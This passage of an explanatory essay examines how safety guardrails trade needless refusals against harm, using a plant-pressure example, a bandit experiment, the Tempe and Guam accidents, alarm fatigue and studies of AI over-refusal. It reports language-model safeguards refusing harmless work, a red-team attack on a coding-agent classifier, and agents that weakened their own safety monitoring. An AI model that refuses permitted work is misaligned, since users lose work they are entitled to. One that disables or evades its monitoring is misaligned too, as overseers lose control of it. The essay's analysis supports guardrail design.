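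That choice makes sense when a false alarm takes up only an analyst's time. A guardrail's false alarm also stops production, and operators who see a hundred false alarms for every real one may stop believing the alarms. If every real misfit were a sticking valve, with a harm probability of 0.2, the average probability of harm after an alarm would be about 0.3%. That is below the harm limit of 1%, so refusing at every alarm would lose more than it saved. Refusal would be worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate fell below about 1 in 500.

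| Alarm rule, per million checks | Real cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, 1% false alarms | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| One signal, 0.1% false alarms | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| Two independent signals, each with 1% false alarms | 81 | 100 | 45% |

Requiring two signals helps most, but only if they really are independent. Two checks on the same loose connector would fail together.

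The other remedy is to limit false alarms over the whole run instead of at each check, as the likelihood-ratio rule does. Suppose 100 of 1,000 plants develop a fault that none of their hypotheses describes. If the alarm catches 90 of those faults and has a 1% chance of ever sounding at each of the other 900 plants, there are about 9 false alarms, and about 91% of all alarms are real. However, the strict threshold this requires delays the alarm. The 1% limit also holds only when one of the hypotheses is true or within the tolerated range, so the tolerance for small errors has to be set first.

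A recent system for detecting misuse of AI has figures close to those in the example. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 rates the safety of each conversation after responding. At a 1% false-positive rate, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. If 1 conversation in 10,000 were harmful, fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be right. But each assessment includes a priority score for human review, so reviewers can start with the worst cases, and the flags can be valuable even if most are wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

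### Evidence that refusal shuts off

Once the guardrail blocks every rise in pressure, it gets readings only at normal pressure. A loose connector and a sticking valve both predict warnings in 30% of hours at that pressure, so the guardrail can't use those readings to work out which is the cause. Lanzani's central bank drifted back to its risky policy as its doubts faded, but a guardrail whose alarm stays on until somebody resets it could refuse forever.

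The obvious experiment is to raise the pressure repeatedly, but those are exactly the actions the guardrail was supposed to prevent. If the two causes start out equally likely, 14 harmless rises would bring the average probability of harm below the limit. But if the valve is sticking, the chance that at least one of those 14 rises causes harm is about 96%. Averaged over the two causes, the experiment has an expected loss of about 48 units.

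An experiment is safe when failure does little harm. Suppose the engineers take the valve out and test it on a bench, where a failure loses 5 units instead of 100. The same 14 trials then have an expected loss of about 2.4 units, excluding the cost of the bench. The valve has an even chance of passing, and if it does, the plant saves 0.9 units in every later hour, so the expected savings make up for the expected loss in about five and a half hours. The equipment itself has to limit the harm, because an experiment that is safe only if C is true relies on the hypothesis it is meant to test.

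Demonstrations are another source of evidence. Bengio and colleagues hoped that a mentor could show the guardrail which actions are harmless. If the plant's records include 14 cases where operators raised the pressure without harm during similar runs of warnings, the guardrail can learn from them at no further risk. New demonstrations do carry risk, because the vessel is no safer when a person raises the pressure than when the agent does.

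Old records can mislead too. If the operators always checked the valve by hand before raising the pressure, their record shows that raising it after a check is safe, but it gives little evidence about an agent that doesn't check. The guardrail would need data on what the operators looked at, or would have to require the agent to carry out the same check.

### Trouble in a part that doesn't matter

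The agent probably does more than control the pressure. It may also order spare parts, schedule cleaning and write the daily report. If the guardrail blocks every action whenever any observation doesn't fit its hypotheses, six unexplained warnings from the vessel will stop the report too.

The number of false stops also grows with the size of the plant. If 100 parts are monitored separately and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 63%, assuming the alarms are independent. Dividing a single false-alarm allowance among the parts would lower this chance, but each alarm would take longer to go off. The guardrail could instead block an action only when the alarm comes from a part that could affect the harm from that action. An action that depends on two parts would then have about a 2% chance of a false stop in a year.

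It is hard to decide which parts those are. The guardrail could change C's warning rate from 5% to 30%, recalculate the harm from each action and exempt every action whose estimate stays the same. But under C, warnings and harm are unrelated, so the estimate for raising the pressure would still be 0.001, and the guardrail would exempt the action that most needs blocking.

A list of exempt actions is safer if it doesn't come from the hypotheses. Engineers can trace the pipes, wiring and shared controls, and exempt an action only if they find no route by which it could affect the vessel. Writing the report would be exempt, but reducing the flow of cooling water would not, even if no hypothesis connects it with the warnings. When the engineers aren't sure, the action should stay blocked. This leaves some needless refusals, but far fewer than a plant-wide stop would.

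### The exploding bandit

Caution already had a large downside in an experiment with no misfit. Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated ten-armed slot machine, called a bandit. An agent pulls one arm at a time, up to 25 times. Ten yes-or-no features describe each arm, and a hidden list determines which features earn reward. An arm's average reward is the number of those features it has, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

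If a single reward is above a fixed level, the machine explodes and the episode ends. That level, about 4.1, is the mean reward of the best arm, averaged over many random machines. The most profitable arms are therefore also the most dangerous. The team chose this to imitate situations in which profit conflicts with safety.

There are 1,024 possible lists, and each is a hypothesis with the same prior. After every pull the agent updates their probabilities, then chooses its next arm at random, favouring those with higher expected rewards. Before each pull, the guardrail removes every arm whose estimated chance of an explosion is above the harm limit. If it removes all ten, the episode ends. The team ran 10,000 episodes and compared four guardrails at several harm limits:

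| Guardrail | Estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Probability under the true list | Almost no explosions at low limits, many at a limit of 0.1 |
| Posterior average | Average over all lists, weighted by posterior | No explosions at low limits; at higher ones, frequent explosions and generally less reward than with the cheating guardrail |
| Credible set | Highest probability in the credible set | Depends strongly on α |
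| Highest product | Probability under the list with the highest product of posterior and harm probability | About as cautious as the credible set with a low α |

A limit of 0.1 was unsafe even with perfect knowledge, because a 10% risk on each of 25 pulls gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

With α close to 1, the credible set contained few lists and the guardrail rarely rejected an arm, so explosions were frequent. The agent also earned more reward, but at a limit of 0.1 early explosions began to reduce it. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, even at the higher limits, so there were few explosions and little reward. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail behaved much like the posterior average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse.

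This caution came from the guarantee, not from misfit, since the true list was always among the 1,024. To keep the chance of failure to 5%, α has to be below 0.05 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.00005. All the lists are then in the credible set before the first pull, including the one on which every feature adds to the reward. Under that list, any arm with three or more features has at least a 13% chance of causing an explosion. In about 57% of random machines, every arm has at least three features, so at a limit of 0.1 the guardrail would end those episodes before the agent had pulled any arm. A misfit rule would add more refusals.

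In the bandit, refusal also prevents learning. Arms share features, so pulling a harmless arm gives evidence about the dangerous ones. This is the kind of safe experiment the plant needs, and a guardrail that rejects all ten arms loses that evidence. However, the low reward is partly due to the rules of the game, since a real plant could keep running at normal pressure after a refusal.

Raising α can leave the harm bound too low for the more dangerous arms. In a separate test, Bengio and colleagues let the agent pull arms at random, without rejections or explosions, and compared the bound with the true harm probability. At higher values of α, the bound held much more often than the theorem guarantees, but it was usually too low for arms with a true harm probability of 0.5. It held so often overall because of the less dangerous arms, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

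### How often deployed safeguards refuse harmless requests

Nobody seems to have measured needless refusals by a misfit rule in practice. The closest evidence concerns language models and their classifiers, which refuse requests that look dangerous. These systems respond to the content of a request rather than to a failure of their hypotheses, so figures on their needless refusals measure a related problem.

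Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent six production models 5,914 harmless prompts in August 2026, most of them from test sets designed to provoke needless refusals. The older sets were close to saturated, meaning that the models now refuse few of their prompts. Jordan counted blocks by the companies' classifiers separately from refusals by the models themselves, a distinction that also matters for other published figures. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports one of the lowest rates of needless refusal of any recent model. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5.1 says that the model's low refusal rates on harmless requests come from tests without the extra safeguards that customers meet, so customers may see more refusals than those rates suggest.

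How often a guardrail refuses depends heavily on the mix of requests. Claude Fable 5's classifiers pass requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to a weaker model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company as saying at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. But *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards disrupted independent tests, cutting the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. A guardrail's false-alarm rate on an ordinary day may similarly be a poor guide to its rate during a week of unusual work.

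Some of this was intentional. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The block affected people asking about lab results or symptoms. The August update cut biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic used more detailed rules about harmless uses and new training data, and checked that the classifier still generally caught dangerous requests. This is a better way to reduce refusals than raising a threshold, but it requires many examples of harmless requests, and a plant with an unexplained fault has few similar cases to use.

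Safeguards can also get in the way of work outside their subject. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that the more restricted version scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, although the tasks involved no cybersecurity. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by letting organisations that do beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity apply for the less restricted version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

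A model that refuses more often isn't reliably safer. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, mostly older ones, and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. On OR-Bench, the models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless prompts. Airavata refused the most, yet still gave harmful answers to 11.70% of harmful prompts, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to only 0.16% of harmful ones. So a designer can't take a high refusal rate as evidence that a guardrail is working, because it may be refusing the wrong prompts.

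### When refusing does the harm

In the plant, refusing loses one unit and an accident loses 100, so the harm limit is 0.01. Other systems have very different limits. For example, an automatic pump might give a hospital patient a drug to keep up their blood pressure. If the patient's readings fit none of the guardrail's hypotheses, the guardrail blocks the next dose. But if going without the drug causes serious harm with a probability of 0.3, the harm limit for giving it should also be about 0.3. Even if the unexplained readings meant that the dose had a 0.2 probability of causing serious harm, four times the usual 0.05, blocking it would be the worse choice.

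A guardrail for a drug pump that a patient depends on needs a fallback other than refusal, such as continuing the current dose and calling a nurse. A system that sends out ambulances could pass the call to a human dispatcher, or send the nearest free ambulance if no dispatcher answers. In both cases the guardrail stops relying on its hypotheses, but the patient doesn't go without treatment while somebody works out what is wrong with the hypotheses.

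Cybersecurity safeguards, for example, can block defensive work, which includes responding to an attack in progress and containing it. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards block less defensive coding than Fable 5's did, but still more than Opus 5's. If a company has an intruder in its network, a blocked request can give the intruder more time there.

Misfit alarms are also likely to sound at the worst moments, because emergencies differ from the data behind the hypotheses. Suppose that 1 hour in 1,000 is an emergency, and that the alarm sounds in half of those hours and in 0.1% of ordinary ones. A third of all refusals would then happen during emergencies. A designer who tested the alarm only on ordinary hours would see a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and miss this problem.

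## When people tune the guardrail to ignore a persistent alarm

People have a reason to get rid of an alarm that keeps stopping work. Suppose the valve in the plant really is sticking. Warnings continue in 30% of hours, and the guardrail has blocked every rise in pressure for a week. Nobody has found the cause, and the plant loses a unit of production with each refusal. The operators can keep looking for what is wrong with C, or they can change the guardrail until it allows the rise in pressure.

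### Five ways to silence an alarm

The most direct way to silence a persistent alarm is to raise its threshold. With δ at 0.01, the alarm sounds at a likelihood ratio of 100, and the six warnings produced a ratio of 161. A threshold of 1,000 would stop the alarm for only a few hours, because the ratio grows about tenfold every seven or eight hours while the fault lasts. After a week it is typically above 10²². Operators who raised the threshold each time the alarm sounded would eventually set it too high for any new fault to reach in time to matter.

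They could also drop the statistic that fails, as the radio expert did. C then fits the readings from the plant's other sensors, but unless someone has found the dropped sensor to be faulty, the guardrail has lost its only evidence of the fault.

A less obvious way is to assume more noise. Suppose the designer decides that the sensor gives a spurious warning in 26% of hours, whatever the state of the equipment. C then predicts warnings in about 30% of hours, so six warnings in 20 hours is an ordinary result, and the harm figure is still 0.001. The change also makes a worsening fault slower to detect. If the fault began to cause warnings in 40% of hours, a fresh likelihood ratio would typically take nearly two weeks to reach 100, compared with about ten hours if C still predicted 5%.

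If most of the warnings come just after a pump starts, someone may tell the guardrail to ignore those hours. C will then fit the rest, and exempting this class of cases can look like good engineering. The exemption is harmless if the pump shakes the sensor, but dangerous if the pump strains the valve.

Approving requests by habit doesn't change the guardrail's settings. But an engineer who has approved dozens of harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it, and the log will still record the approval as a human decision.

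### Telling silencing from revision

When the hypotheses are wrong, changing the model is the right response, and a good change will also stop the alarm. Tuning the guardrail to ignore the alarm stops it too, so its stopping is weak evidence that the model has improved. To help distinguish the two, reviewers can check whether the revised model predicts readings that arrive after the change. They can also check whether somebody has recalculated the probability of harm under the revised model instead of copying the old figure.

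| Change | Predicts new readings? | Harm worked out again? | Harm bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | No, C still predicts 5% | No | 0.001 |
| Stop counting warnings | Nobody checks | No | 0.001 |
| Assume spurious warnings | Yes | No | 0.001 |
| Exempt hours after a pump starts | Only for the other hours | No | 0.001 |
| Approve by habit | No | No | 0.001 |
| Find and model a loose connector | Yes | Yes | 0.001 |
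| Find and model a sticking valve | Yes | Yes | 0.2 |

Predicting the warning rate isn't enough. The assumption that the warnings are spurious predicts the same rate as the loose connector and gives the same harm figure. But the designer who assumed noise has only made the predicted rate match the observed one, without explaining why the warnings have nothing to do with the vessel, which an engineer who has found the connector can do.

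A change can also pass the harm test and fail the prediction test. Suppose the engineer guesses that the valve is sticking and sets the harm figure to 0.2, but there are no warnings in the next 20 hours. Under her hypothesis the chance of that is about 0.0008, so she is probably wrong about the cause, even though she was careful about harm.

Raising a threshold doesn't always silence an alarm. Tolerating warning rates from 2% to 9% also makes the alarm less sensitive, but the designer chose that range based on the harm limit before any alarm went off, and a fault that causes warnings in 30% of hours still triggers it. Widening the range to include 30% after an alarm would silence it.

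The prediction test is practical for AI systems too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that blocks dangerous actions by the company's coding agent. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier and shared some of its successful attacks. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment it protects, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested the revised version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The revised version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. A classifier that had only memorised the shared attacks would not have improved this way on unseen ones.

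### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber was developing to drive itself killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, the NTSB, reconstructed what the software had computed. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of what they had detected:

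| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
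| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software predicted the object's path without using its earlier positions. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not included the possibility that a pedestrian was trying to cross outside a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software was meant to check the hazard while the human operator took over, but it gave her no alert when the delay began. When the second was up, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Its design ruled out braking hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the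 woman at 39 mph.

The first four seconds most closely resemble misfit. The classifications worked like hypotheses, the right one was missing, and the constant switching was a sign that none of the others fitted. The software didn't measure this, and by ignoring her earlier positions it discarded the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. A guardrail would make a similar mistake if it restarted its likelihood ratio after every warning. One warning in the first hour raises a new ratio only to 10, so the ratio would hardly ever reach 100.

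The likeness is weaker for the delay, although the delay looks the most like silencing. It held back a response to a predicted collision, and by then the prediction was correct. The delay also probably mattered less than the software's limits on how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. By a rough calculation, a car that started braking at 1.2 seconds but kept to those limits would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

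Other protections had also failed. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been paying attention. Volvo's own emergency braking was off while Uber's software drove, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

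Uber's operators already knew the missing hypothesis, that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators said they occasionally met people crossing this way. Their training also prepared them for it.

After the crash, Uber revised the software so that it could predict a pedestrian crossing in the middle of a block and kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed. The company also shortened the delay as a trial, then removed it, and allowed hard braking to soften an impact. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. The revision passes the harm test because the software calculates the risk of a collision from the path it predicts. The simulation is weaker evidence on the prediction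 test because the engineers already knew what had happened in the crash. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph.

### The warning system at Guam

On 6 August 1997 a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into a hill about three miles short of the airport on Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain* (2000) attributes the crash mainly to the captain's poor briefing and execution of the approach and the rest of the crew's failure to monitor it. It lists the Federal Aviation Administration's decision to inhibit a ground-based warning system as one of the contributing causes.

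The system warned air traffic controllers when an aircraft descended, or was about to descend, below a safe altitude. When the agency installed it in 1990, it covered a circle with a radius of 55 nautical miles, or about 100 kilometres. Controllers received many warnings that they considered false alarms. In 1993 the agency's technicians prepared software that switched off the warnings within 54 nautical miles, leaving only a ring one nautical mile wide. That ring covered less than 4% of the original area, and none of it was near the airport.

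The change was meant to be temporary. It took effect in February 1995, and in July an inspection team noted it as an "informational" item, which required no action. New software in April 1996 included the same restriction. A second inspection, in April 1997, didn't mention it. Four months later the aircraft crashed, and a simulation showed that the original settings would have produced a warning 64 seconds before impact. The NTSB judged that this was enough time for the radar controller to alert the tower, the tower to alert the crew, and the crew to climb away.

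This is a clear case of exempting a class, which here included every landing at the airport. Nobody seems to have worked out how likely a crash was without the warnings, and the agency couldn't give the investigators the specific reasons for the change.

But the system at Guam compared an aircraft's altitude with a limit rather than measuring misfit, so its alarms were directly about danger, whereas the plant's alarm shows only that C is wrong about something. The Guam system also couldn't block anything, so a warning would have helped only if the radar controller had noticed it, and he wasn't monitoring the flight. A second radar display showed a visual warning, starting six seconds before the crash, and he took no action until more than a minute afterwards. The inhibited system would have sounded an alarm as well, and much earlier, so it would probably have got his attention.

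The false alarms were a real problem, but the agency had other ways to reduce them. Seventeen days after the crash, it restored the full system with adjusted settings that produced fewer false alarms. Controllers then had about 18 nuisance alarms a day, or more than 6,000 a year, which is still enough for controllers to start ignoring them. Work continued to bring the number down.

### What people do when alarms are usually wrong

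Measurements of how often hospital alarms matter depend heavily on the definition. *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* cites studies in which 85% to 99% of alarms were false or clinically insignificant. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* reports about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, or one every 105 seconds, and that more than 80% of alarms need no clinical response. But *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study in which only 15.3% of alarms were false and 70.8% were valid.

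These figures can all be right, because a valid alarm may reflect a real change that corrects itself within seconds. A misfit alarm can likewise be valid but unrelated to harm. If a loose connector sets one off, the operators will probably trust the next one less, even though the first one worked as intended.

According to *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a review, staff who hear too many alarms come to mistrust them and respond more slowly, and some turn down the volume or disable alarms. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. This figure is self-reported and doesn't measure the share of alarms ignored.

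Interviews in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* show how people come to ignore a persistent alarm. One nurse said that if the same alarm had been sounding for days, they would silence it without checking the patient. Another said a colleague had her back to a patient whose blood pressure suddenly dropped. Someone had silenced the alarm, so nobody noticed in time. Staff resuscitated the patient, but the recovery was not as good as they had hoped.

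AI coding agents provide more direct measurements because many ask the user before running a command or changing a file, and the software records every answer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts.

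If nearly all the commands are safe, a careful user would approve nearly all of them too, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they do look at some requests, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

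These numbers come from a company explaining why it replaced manual approval with its own classifier. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. The experiment looked at how many prompts people had already seen but didn't vary the share that were dangerous, so it can't show how quickly attention recovers when a higher share of alarms is real. Still, the testers approved more than 86% of dangerous commands, and asking the plant's engineer becomes worse than refusing once she approves about 14% of cases without looking. Even if people working on their own code approved dangerous commands half as often, they would be far over that limit.

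Users also exempt whole classes of commands. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed. In auto mode, the software ignores the broadest rules, so the commands they cover still go through the classifier.

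### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The best-supported remedy is to require people to revise the hypotheses after repeated alarms. At Guam, adjusting the settings made it possible to restore the warnings within three weeks, after two and a half years without them. At Uber, revising the model gave the software more than four seconds to brake, whereas removing the delay alone would have gained one second. Apollo's attacks on the coding classifier showed that a revision can improve results on cases the designers haven't seen. None of these is a controlled comparison with other remedies, but in each case the revision addressed the source of the errors.

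Two alarms are enough to trigger the duty. With δ at 0.01, the 1% limit on false alarms applies again to the new ratio that starts after a reset, so the probability of two false alarms in a row is at most 1 in 10,000. People under pressure to meet this duty may accept the first new hypothesis that fits, so the prediction and harm tests should apply to whatever they propose.

An expiry date would have helped at Guam, where a temporary suppression lasted two and a half years and persisted through a change of software, because somebody would have had to justify renewing it. No study in this area seems to have compared suppressions that expire with ones that don't, so the case for expiry dates rests on accidents like this one.

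Having suppressions expire helps less when danger is frequent. If the valve is sticking and the agent raises the pressure every hour, even a 20-hour suppression will almost certainly end in harm. The plant's operators should therefore be able to silence the alarm temporarily, but not turn off the refusal. The guardrail should also keep calculating the ratio during that time, so that the evidence is available when the suppression ends.

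Logging each override takes little effort and lets an investigator see who changed what. But both accidents suggest that records do little unless somebody has to act on them. The inspectors at Guam wrote down the restriction, but no action followed. The NTSB found that Uber rarely reviewed the video from the cameras facing its operators. After the crash, the company installed a system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor, who has to examine the video. A guardrail could similarly report each override to a named person with the authority to reverse it.

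The person who sets the threshold should not be the one who loses production when the guardrail refuses. After its crash, Uber made its operational safety and training teams independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars. The NTSB welcomed the company's changes in safety management as a beginning, but nobody has measured what this separation achieved. Separate approval can also fail, as it did in Guam, where a regional office approved the restriction that the local facility had asked for and it stayed in place. When the agency surveyed air traffic staff after the crash there, they disagreed about who had the authority to change the settings.

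Complete separation could cause the opposite problem. A safety team that isn't held responsible for lost production has little reason to fix an alarm that sounds too often, and the operators will then look for ways around it. The team could instead control the threshold but be held responsible for needless refusals, for example by having to find the cause of each alarm within a fixed time.

The agent should have no access to these settings. The case for this precaution grew stronger in October 2026, when ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that agents had weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

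Hospitals have tried to manage the problem through policy. *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* describes a patient-safety goal from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. The commission tells hospitals to identify their most important alarms and to set policies for disabling alarms and changing their settings. A plant could likewise start by listing the few alarms that nobody may silence without a new hypothesis, but a written policy may not be enough. In 1990, after an airliner hit power cables inside an inhibited area near Kansas City, the NTSB asked the aviation agency to keep such areas as small as possible. The agency issued guidance, and the board closed the matter as acceptable in January 1994, 13 months before the restriction at Guam took effect.
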